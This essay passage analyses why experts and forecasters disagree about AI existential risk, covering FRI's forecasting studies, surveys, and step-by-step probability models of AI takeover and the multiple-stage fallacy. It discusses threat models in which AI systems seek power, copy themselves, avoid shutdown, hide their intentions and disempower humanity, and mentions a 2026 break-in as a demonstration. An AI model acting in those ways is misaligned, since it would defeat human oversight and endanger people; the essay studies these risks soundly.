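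The AI experts and superforecasters continued to disagree. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the two groups disagreed most about AI.

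Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they had been looking for confirmation of their existing views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but the difference between short-run and long-run forecasts has an innocent explanation, since anyone who expects the danger to come from systems far beyond present ones should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

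Critics blamed the design of the exercise. Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that discussing it for a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions could not make up for that. Others complained that few of the experts knew much about machine learning and that discussion dwindled over the months. One participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, found it tedious to reword the same scepticism for about 60 slightly different questions and said the exercise felt "a bit like a push poll". The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

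The wording of a question can change estimates of existential risk more than debate does. Members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another, so a change of a percentage point or two after a debate is hard to interpret.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

FRI tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only AI risk as the subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants who were recruited. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned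 participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Their recruitment started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's positions. Both sides were forecasting "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

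| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Argument explains little of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learnt more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that left people alive, which the definition of catastrophe did not include. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who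 corrected a typing error.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. The sceptics could explain why AI systems with different goals might all seek resources, and the concerned group could explain why killing every human would be difficult. The researchers acknowledge that someone can list an argument without appreciating its strength, and a few participants complained that the other side still didn't understand them.

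A more serious limitation is how FRI chose the participants. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament without becoming worried, and the concerned group included people who worked on AI safety for a living. The study shows that eight weeks of good discussion did little to change the minds of 22 people like these, but it is much weaker evidence about people meeting the arguments for the first time. Scientists in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

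An outsider has no neutral way to split the difference between the groups. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric average of the odds, which treats a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as equal to a move from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, gives about 1.7%. These results differ by a factor of about six, so the outsider still has to decide which group's reasons are better.

### What would close the gap

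The two groups could have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. Suppose both thought the risk was 40% if AI developed some dangerous ability by 2030 and zero if it did not. A concerned forecaster who gave that ability a 50% chance of appearing would put the risk at 20%, and a sceptic who gave it a 0.25% chance would put it at 0.1%. These risk estimates are close to the actual medians. The disagreement would end in 2030, when both forecasters would know whether AI had developed the ability.

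Rosenberg and colleagues, together with the participants, thought of about 250 candidate cruxes, picked 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and studied four in more depth. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. That figure is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecasters think each one is, so a surprising answer could narrow the gap more.

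The figure is small partly because a forecaster's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. Someone who now says 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above. Sceptics with very low forecasts must expect that almost nothing will change their minds much.

The cruxes also differed between the groups. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research. Sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from real demonstrations of AI seeking power, because they distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see the behaviour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives an example of what a fairly informative question would look like for each side:

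| | Risk now | Chance that the event happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The event lowers the concerned forecaster's estimate of the risk and raises the sceptic's. Even after the event that worries the sceptic most, the sceptic's estimate would still be only about half the concerned forecaster's estimate after unusually good news.

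The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is much closer to a demonstration than anything the sceptics had seen in the spring of 2023, though it isn't the kind of event the METR question covers. It would now be fair to ask those who said demonstrations would shift their views how far this one has.

The groups were closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, the medians were 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. The groups differed most on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

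Some of their disagreement had little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also differed over how far to trust an argument with many steps. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That can be sensible, since trusted colleagues may have noticed something new, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the whole group can keep the same view for a long time.

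One of the sceptics wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that a risk of 0.1% to 1% was frighteningly high. Another participant thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. For people who think that way, closing the gap between forecasts would make little practical difference.

### The main disagreements in podcast interviews

Adversarial collaboration is slow and needs willing participants. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the same disagreements in recorded speech. They took nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists and technology executives, and used language models to break each guest's opinions about AI into premises. They classified these premises, including those left unstated, as current facts, forecasts, causal claims,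 definitions or value judgements.

The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from different speakers gave 9,182 pairs, and the conclusions conflicted in 82% of them. The researchers then looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values, although current facts made up 39% of the premises.

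Yann LeCun, for example, thinks the dangers are manageable because AI will improve gradually and countermeasures will spread along with it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control of superintelligence impossible, thinks a single failure could be final. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could repair the damage done by bad ones. Their dispute resembles the one between Collier and Harms over how many attempts humanity gets.

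Koçak and colleagues conclude that more research could narrow the debate, at least for onlookers, because evidence bears on causes and forecasts in a way it doesn't on values. FRI's results suggest this may take a long time, because even a disagreement entirely about what will happen can depend on events after 2030.

The method sorts people by the premises they dispute, so it can miss disagreements about how much weight to give an argument with many premises and no direct observation behind it. FRI's sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about this. Two people could find every step plausible and still differ on it, and none of the five types of premise describes that difference well. The study also covers only one podcast, whose guests are mostly prominent and talkative, and relies on language models for the sorting. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments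 against the summaries and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but it doesn't test whether the models found the right roots.

### What has happened to their forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Overall, the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Language models did much better than expected on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, while experts had given 24.6%.

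Tournament participants also predicted when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median prediction was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These misses give some reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI. They are weaker evidence about who is right about extinction, because the sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI by the end of the century and still thought catastrophe very unlikely. The misses cast the most doubt on the sceptics' forecast of 2450 for when AI will displace humans. Sceptics who were a decade too slow on mathematics might also be too slow on this, and an earlier date would move some of their thousand-year risk into this century. How much would move depends on why they chose such a late date. Some of them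 expected AI's physical abilities to lag behind its mental ones, and a mathematics medal is not evidence against that.

### The Munk Debate

Staged debates are a cruder measure of persuasion. At a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The Munk Debates award victory to whichever side gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still supported the motion.

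A net change of three points could mean that 3% of the audience switched sides, or that 20% switched one way and 17% the other. The vote also doesn't record probabilities. Someone whose estimated chance of extinction fell from 30% to 3% might reasonably vote for the motion both times, because a 3% chance is still a threat. Pinker's complaint that such votes depend on who turns up also applies here.

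### Whether sceptics have simply not read the arguments

Many people who are worried about AI think the sceptics would be worried too if they knew the literature. The best direct evidence on this is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about the risk.

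Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. Instrumental convergence is the main reason forecasters give for expecting AI to seek power, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew the safety literature better were usually more worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

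Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. He calls the link strong in his conclusion, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People interested in the subject may also have been more likely to answer the survey email.

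Field's survey did include an experiment, which randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past that part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

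### Trammell's selection argument

In *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell describes another way a pattern like Field's could arise. People have limited time, so they stop reading a long argument if its opening seems unpromising. Those who finish are mostly people who found it promising from the start. They will tend to agree with it even if it is bad, because most of those who would have rejected it have already stopped reading. Agreement among people who have studied an argument is therefore biased evidence that it is a good one.

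A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear a two-minute version of the case for AI extinction. It appeals to 200, and 80% of those are worried. The other 800 find it unpromising, and 10% of those are worried for some other reason. 150 of the first group and 40 of the second go on to study the literature, and nobody changes their mind from reading it.

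| | Studied the literature | Did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Worried | 124 | 116 | 240 |
| Share worried | 65% | 14% | 24% |

In a survey, researchers who know the literature would be more than four times as likely to be worried as those who don't, even though reading it had no effect. Readers could still be more worried than non-readers even if reading reassured people. If study cut the worried share of the first group's readers from 80% to 60%, about 49% of all those who had studied the literature would still be worried, compared with 14% of those who had not.

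Field's correlations fit this explanation as well as they fit his own. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary tool has little reason to learn what instrumental convergence means, so scepticism may come first and lead to unfamiliarity. Both explanations could be true, and his survey can't show how much each contributes because it asked most of its questions at one point in time.

Researchers could separate them only by getting people to study an argument they would otherwise have dropped. FRI's collaboration came close to that because it paid sceptics to stay. After a median of 80 hours, their median forecast had risen by 0.02 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to do the reading, but it would be stronger evidence if the sceptics had been new to the subject. A better study would recruit machine-learning researchers who had never heard of instrumental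 convergence, randomly assign half of them to a month of paid reading, and include work by the best critics in the reading list.

Trammell's point weakens appeals to the opinion of people who have studied the case, but it doesn't rebut the case itself. People who study almost any subject select themselves in this way. Most people who become geologists already believe that the Earth is very old, and they are right. Outsiders trust geologists because evidence from rocks, fossils and radioactive decay would have exposed a mistake. AI safety researchers have fewer checks of that kind on their forecasts, so selection does more to weaken their agreement as evidence.

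The same reasoning applies to agreement among critics. A psychologist who has spent years collecting failed predictions of doom has also kept studying what seemed promising to him. It is still fair to ask whether critics have engaged with the arguments when they get those arguments wrong, but not if only agreement would count as proof of engagement.

### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

All of these studies measure persuasion or the resulting opinions. An argument for a forecast is sound if its premises are true and make the conclusion as probable as the argument claims. An audience may reject a sound argument because it distrusts the speaker, or accept a bad one because it is vivid. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the odds of greater agreement with an opponent were about 37% higher among people who believed they were debating an AI than among those who believed they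 were debating a human. This is only a correlation, and people may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because they found themselves agreeing with it. But if beliefs about the speaker do affect persuasion, an argument's success depends partly on something other than its quality.

So the Munk audience's small shift and the sceptics' failure to move in 2023 are hardly evidence against the case for concern about AI. People's reasons for changing their estimates are more useful than how far they moved. Three concerned forecasters lowered their estimates because governments had responded faster than they expected. That is a good reason if governments keep it up, which an outsider can check.

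FRI's participants also recorded what they expected to happen and how each event should change their estimates. Most of their questions will resolve in 2030, when anyone can check which group was more accurate about the years to 2030 and whether its members changed their minds as much as they had said they would. FRI leaves open how much success on those questions should increase trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100.

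## Breaking the forecast into steps and multiplying

FRI's two groups disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps, and sceptics can put their side of that disagreement as a calculation. If extinction requires several things to go wrong, its probability is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the list. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

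The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is always true. A critic can use it to accept that every step is likely and still conclude that extinction isn't. Five steps with an 80% chance each give about a 33% chance of extinction, and five steps with a 50% chance each give about 3%. People disagree about whether all the steps are necessary and whether anyone can estimate the conditional probabilities.

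### Carlsmith's six premises

One influential calculation of this kind came from someone who was worried. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. (He later cut his report to less than half its length, as *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.) He used six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

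1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

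Carlsmith's numbers multiplied to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Other people put their own numbers on the same premises and got very different results. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported 3%, then raised it to about 4% after deciding he had set the fourth premise too low. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, multiplied 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 and got 30%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called 5% "much too low". Lifland's result is six times Carlsmith's original one, but estimates only about 35% higher at each of six steps are enough to produce that difference.

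Lifland also thought that the list pushed readers towards low numbers. It leads them to ask how likely some particular AI system is to disempower humanity, when safety requires that no developer deploys such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would is 65%. Lifland suggested asking instead how likely humanity is to reach a stable, good outcome. Carlsmith agreed that his report could have stressed the need for every developer to avoid disaster more. But he thought Lifland's alternative was too broad, because it included human misuse of aligned AI, merely mediocre outcomes, and dangers unrelated to AI.

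### How Bentham's Bulldog reaches 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the same method in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and estimated the chance of each, assuming those listed before it had failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
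| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 0.3 |
| Better alignment methods work where ordinary training failed | 70% | 0.3 |
| A near miss leads people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% | 0.4 |
| Superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

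He gives a 90% chance that somebody will build superintelligent agents, because progress is fast, trillions of dollars are going into AI, and companies already build systems that carry out plans. The remaining 10% covers a global ban and the possibility that AI never gets much beyond chatbots.

Bentham's Bulldog is confident in ordinary training because developers reward a model for behaviour they like in many different situations, much as someone might train a rat with food and shocks. He adds that present models are friendly and that their visible reasoning contains no serious plans for takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use birth control. Bentham's Bulldog replies that developers, unlike evolution, can choose training situations with later behaviour in mind. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened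 after he wrote this, makes the friendliness of present models less reassuring.

He thinks researchers will probably find a better method if ordinary training fails. They can run a model through the same situation repeatedly, study its internal workings, offer it fake opportunities to misbehave, and use less capable AI to help with the research.

He puts the chance of a near miss at 60% because an AI able to take over would have predecessors with similar desires and less ability. One of those would probably try something alarming and fail, and he expects people to react as they did to nuclear power after Chernobyl. His last figure is a 20% chance that an AI would need experiments it couldn't hide, or that no cheap way of killing everyone exists. He lowered this from 30%, which had made the total about 2.3%, after learning that an AI model could probably run on a PC.

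The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AI will lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way at about 8%, so his total is around 10%.

Modest changes at each step can greatly change the product. A reader who trusts each safeguard a little less than Bentham's Bulldog does might use 0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which multiply to about 13%. Moving each of his numbers by the same amount in the other direction, to 0.85, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, gives 0.12%. The higher result is about a hundred times the lower one, although neither set of numbers differs from his by more than 20 percentage points at any step.

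The result depends most on the two alignment steps. If both were certain to fail, the product would rise from 2.6% to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%. So even if he accepted everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about alignment, he would need further arguments to go higher. If people also ignored every near miss, the product would be 72%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks such calculations tend to go wrong through what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. His main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Trump won the nomination, although a 50% chance at each stage would have given him an overall chance of less than 2%.

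Yudkowsky's explanation, quoted in the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), has three parts, one of which is that people update too little after each step. A forecaster estimating the probability of a late step has to assume that all the earlier ones have happened, and anyone who had watched them happen would have learnt a great deal. For example, forecasters who saw Trump win the early contests should have concluded that they had misjudged Republican voters, and raised Trump's chances in the later ones. Yudkowsky thinks people adjust much less when they only imagine such a surprise.

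People also ignore other routes to the event. If it can happen without one of the listed steps, multiplying by that step's probability makes the estimate too low.

Forecasters who break a prediction into steps tend to give every step a middling probability. Multiplying enough of these probabilities can make any outcome look improbable, so a forecaster who wants a low answer will be tempted to add more steps.

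The blogger who quoted this had a stake in the matter, because Yudkowsky had used his estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, as an especially bad example. The blogger replied that all his probabilities were conditional, that he knew of no other likely route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps fully. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who get from each stage of a purchase to the next, and that this works fairly well.

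That is a good defence of the method, but a shop can estimate each step from data by counting how many visitors put something in a basket and how many of those go on to pay. AI forecasters have no such data for estimating how likely better methods are to succeed if ordinary training fails.

### Whether the review commits it

Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge that he had committed the fallacy. He said that at each step he explicitly assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget to multiply the probabilities of the steps an argument depends on. He also thought Trump's case was different, because a candidate who gets through three stages will very likely get through the rest, while extinction would still be far from guaranteed if people built misaligned agents and no warning came.

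Max Harms, who had defended the book against Collier, replied that a forecaster can state a condition and still fail to apply it. His best evidence is the third line of the table, which assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Bentham's Bulldog bases his optimism there partly on directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. These are versions of ordinary training, so he is partly counting the same reasons twice.

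Harms took the second line to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. When a reader suggested that the line meant current methods in general, Harms conceded that much of his criticism of it might not hold. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because more of the methods in the third line would then already have failed.

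Harms suggested merging the two alignment steps. Together they give alignment a 91% chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), which sounds much bolder than two separate 70% chances. Someone asked directly whether developers will align superintelligence by any method might say 75%, which would make the product 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 7.2%.

Harms also split the near miss into steps. An AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, join forces against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own point that five 80% chances multiply to about one in three. Using one in three instead of 60% raises the total to about 4.4%. Critics can therefore split survival into steps as easily as extinction. But Harms's version has the same weakness, since joining forces against a dangerous AI would make people more likely to win and to keep a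 ban in place.

His clearest example reverses the argument by multiplying chances of survival, which makes doom look likely. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive each year in turn. A forecaster who knows nothing particular about some distant year, such as 2093, might give a 99% chance of surviving it, given survival until then. Doing this for every year gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of doom, even though each yearly estimate sounded reassuring.

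The 63% is too high if safe years are evidence of safety. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero. The risk in the first year is then 1%, as in Harms's example, but the risk over the century is about 43%, because each safe year makes it more likely that the danger is zero. A forecaster who gives every year the same 99% chance of safety has updated too little, which is the first of Yudkowsky's three mistakes.

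Harms mentions three routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out: people misusing an obedient AI, a slow loss of control through competition, and a single rogue system among many safe ones. Bentham's Bulldog's separate 8% estimate covers at least the first. The rogue system is more of a problem for his forecast, because "ordinary training makes them safe" then has to be true of every system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

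Harms also says that survival through a ban shouldn't count against the book, because its title is conditional. He is right, but this hardly affects the comparison. By Bentham's Bulldog's estimates, the chance that people build superintelligent agents and never shut them down is 0.9 × (0.91 + 0.09 × 0.4), or about 85%, and catastrophe happens in about 3% of those cases. Bentham's Bulldog therefore still disagrees with the title almost completely.

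### Steps with a shared cause

A forecaster can also go wrong when one unknown fact affects several steps. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Ordinary training and better methods each fail with probability 0.55 if it is hard and 0.05 if it is easy. Taken alone, each fails with probability 0.3, and multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 gives 9%. But the chance that both fail is

0.5 × 0.55² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.1525,

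or about 15%. The first failure is strong evidence that alignment is hard, and raises the probability of that from 50% to about 92%. The second safeguard then fails with probability 0.51.

If Bentham's Bulldog overlooked an effect of this size, correcting it would raise his estimate from 2.6% to 4.4%. Whether a near miss leads people to shut the AI down might also depend on how hard it is to align, because an AI that is hard to align may also be good at hiding its intentions. If people fail to shut it down with probability 0.65 in the hard world and 0.15 in the easy one, the average is still his 0.4, but the total rises to about 7%, even though each safeguard is as reliable on average as before.

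He may have allowed for all this, since he says that his numbers are conditional. In that case he must have started with a very high opinion of the better methods. If their chance of failure is only 0.3 after ordinary training has failed, it would have been about 0.18 before anyone knew how training had gone, assuming that the hard and easy worlds affect it in the same proportion as in the example.

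The failure of one safeguard can also make later ones more reliable. If ordinary training failed conspicuously, companies might spend more on better methods, and governments might intervene sooner. Three of FRI's concerned forecasters lowered their estimates for a similar reason after the release of GPT-4. So a forecaster has to say what people would learn from an early failure and how they would react.

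### Four survival stories

Multiplying probabilities can also support concern about AI catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen.

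- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed if, and only if, all four of these survival stories fail. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. It doesn't include rule by AI systems that leave people largely free in their personal lives.

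The paper raises problems for each story. AI is attracting a lot of talent and money, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would require agreement among rivals who each gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment is doubtful because AI systems will compete with humans for resources and will have reason to resist human control. If some systems were harmless because they had no interest in humans and left for space, companies would go back to developing ones that stayed and were useful. Oversight depends on fallible people and devices, such as a shutdown switch, and small risks of failure add up over thousands of years.

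Cappelen and his co-authors then estimate the chance of destruction for several imaginary forecasters. The percentage for each story is conditional on the stories to its left having failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
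| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save humanity, that leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, the reader has to believe there is a more than 75% chance that alignment or oversight would then succeed.

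Two of their figures are wrong. They say that a forecaster who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25% should put destruction between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴. They also say that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist thinks destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does, and their chances of survival are 34% and 99.99% respectively. Neither mistake affects the main argument.

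A more serious objection is that the moderate optimist's 6.25% depends on counting exactly four stories. Adding a fifth with an even chance of success cuts it to 3.1%, and a sixth cuts it to 1.6%. Yudkowsky's complaint about middling numbers therefore applies here too, even though this calculation supports concern. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that other stories are possible but see no reason why they would vindicate the strong optimist. They may be right, but adding just the fifth story is enough to bring the moderate optimist's estimate below 5%.

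The condition about 75% is also less demanding than it sounds. Bentham's Bulldog meets it easily because he gives alignment alone a 91% chance. The philosophers would have to show that he is wrong about alignment, and some of their reasons don't show that. For instance, they argue that companies will build AI workers to serve one firm against its competitors, and that this will bring AI into conflict with humans. But human employees do the same for their firms, and very few of them want to destroy humanity. Competition for resources and control is a better reason, which Bentham's Bulldog has to answer.

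The long time frame makes oversight look especially weak. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 95% over 3,000 years, but only about 7% over the next 75. The paper's numbers are therefore hard to compare with forecasts for this century. As with Harms's hundred years, it is also unclear whether the annual risk would stay the same as people gained experience. The authors expect new abilities to keep outpacing old safety methods, which would prevent the risk from falling steadily to zero.

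They also claim that their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who now have to explain how humanity will survive. The approach does make sceptics say what they are relying on. But someone who thinks powerful AI would probably be harmless needs a special explanation of survival only if there is already good reason to expect destruction, and merely asserting the second premise doesn't provide that reason.

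### Adding up the routes to disaster

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model with one by Soares. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires all six conditions, while in Soares's any one of several is enough. Soares's approach avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but it makes the opposite mistake easy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a forecaster who adds up many routes and slightly overestimates each one can make almost any event look likely. Ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but if the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been at most 10%. Simple addition also double-counts cases in which two routes occur together.

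People rarely write this sum down. They more often call the case for disaster "disjunctive", which makes the overestimate harder to catch. Harms does something like this when he says that the story in which humans stay in power is vulnerable from many directions but doesn't estimate how much the other directions add. Lifland, by contrast, gives a 30% chance that Carlsmith's six premises all hold and a 35% to 40% chance of any catastrophe caused by AI, so the other routes add five to ten percentage points. For Bentham's Bulldog, they add about eight, three times as much as the route he analysed in detail.

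### When multiplication is sound

Multiplication works best against a claim of near certainty. For five necessary steps to have a joint probability of 95%, their conditional probabilities must average about 99%. A critic who can establish a reasonable doubt about one or two of the steps has refuted the claim. The critic doesn't need precise numbers or independent steps, because the steps can't be more probable together than the least probable one is alone. For example, if there is a 20% chance that ordinary training will make superintelligence safe, the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is at most 80%.

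Harms replies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask readers to finish their short book more than 90% confident that its title is true. That is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares are themselves nearly certain, and the calculation is a good objection to their confidence unless they can defend near-certainty at every step.

The same rule can justify a low forecast if the critic has strong evidence against one necessary step. If the chance of AI overpowering humanity were below 1%, the chance of extinction by that route would be too, however likely the other steps were.

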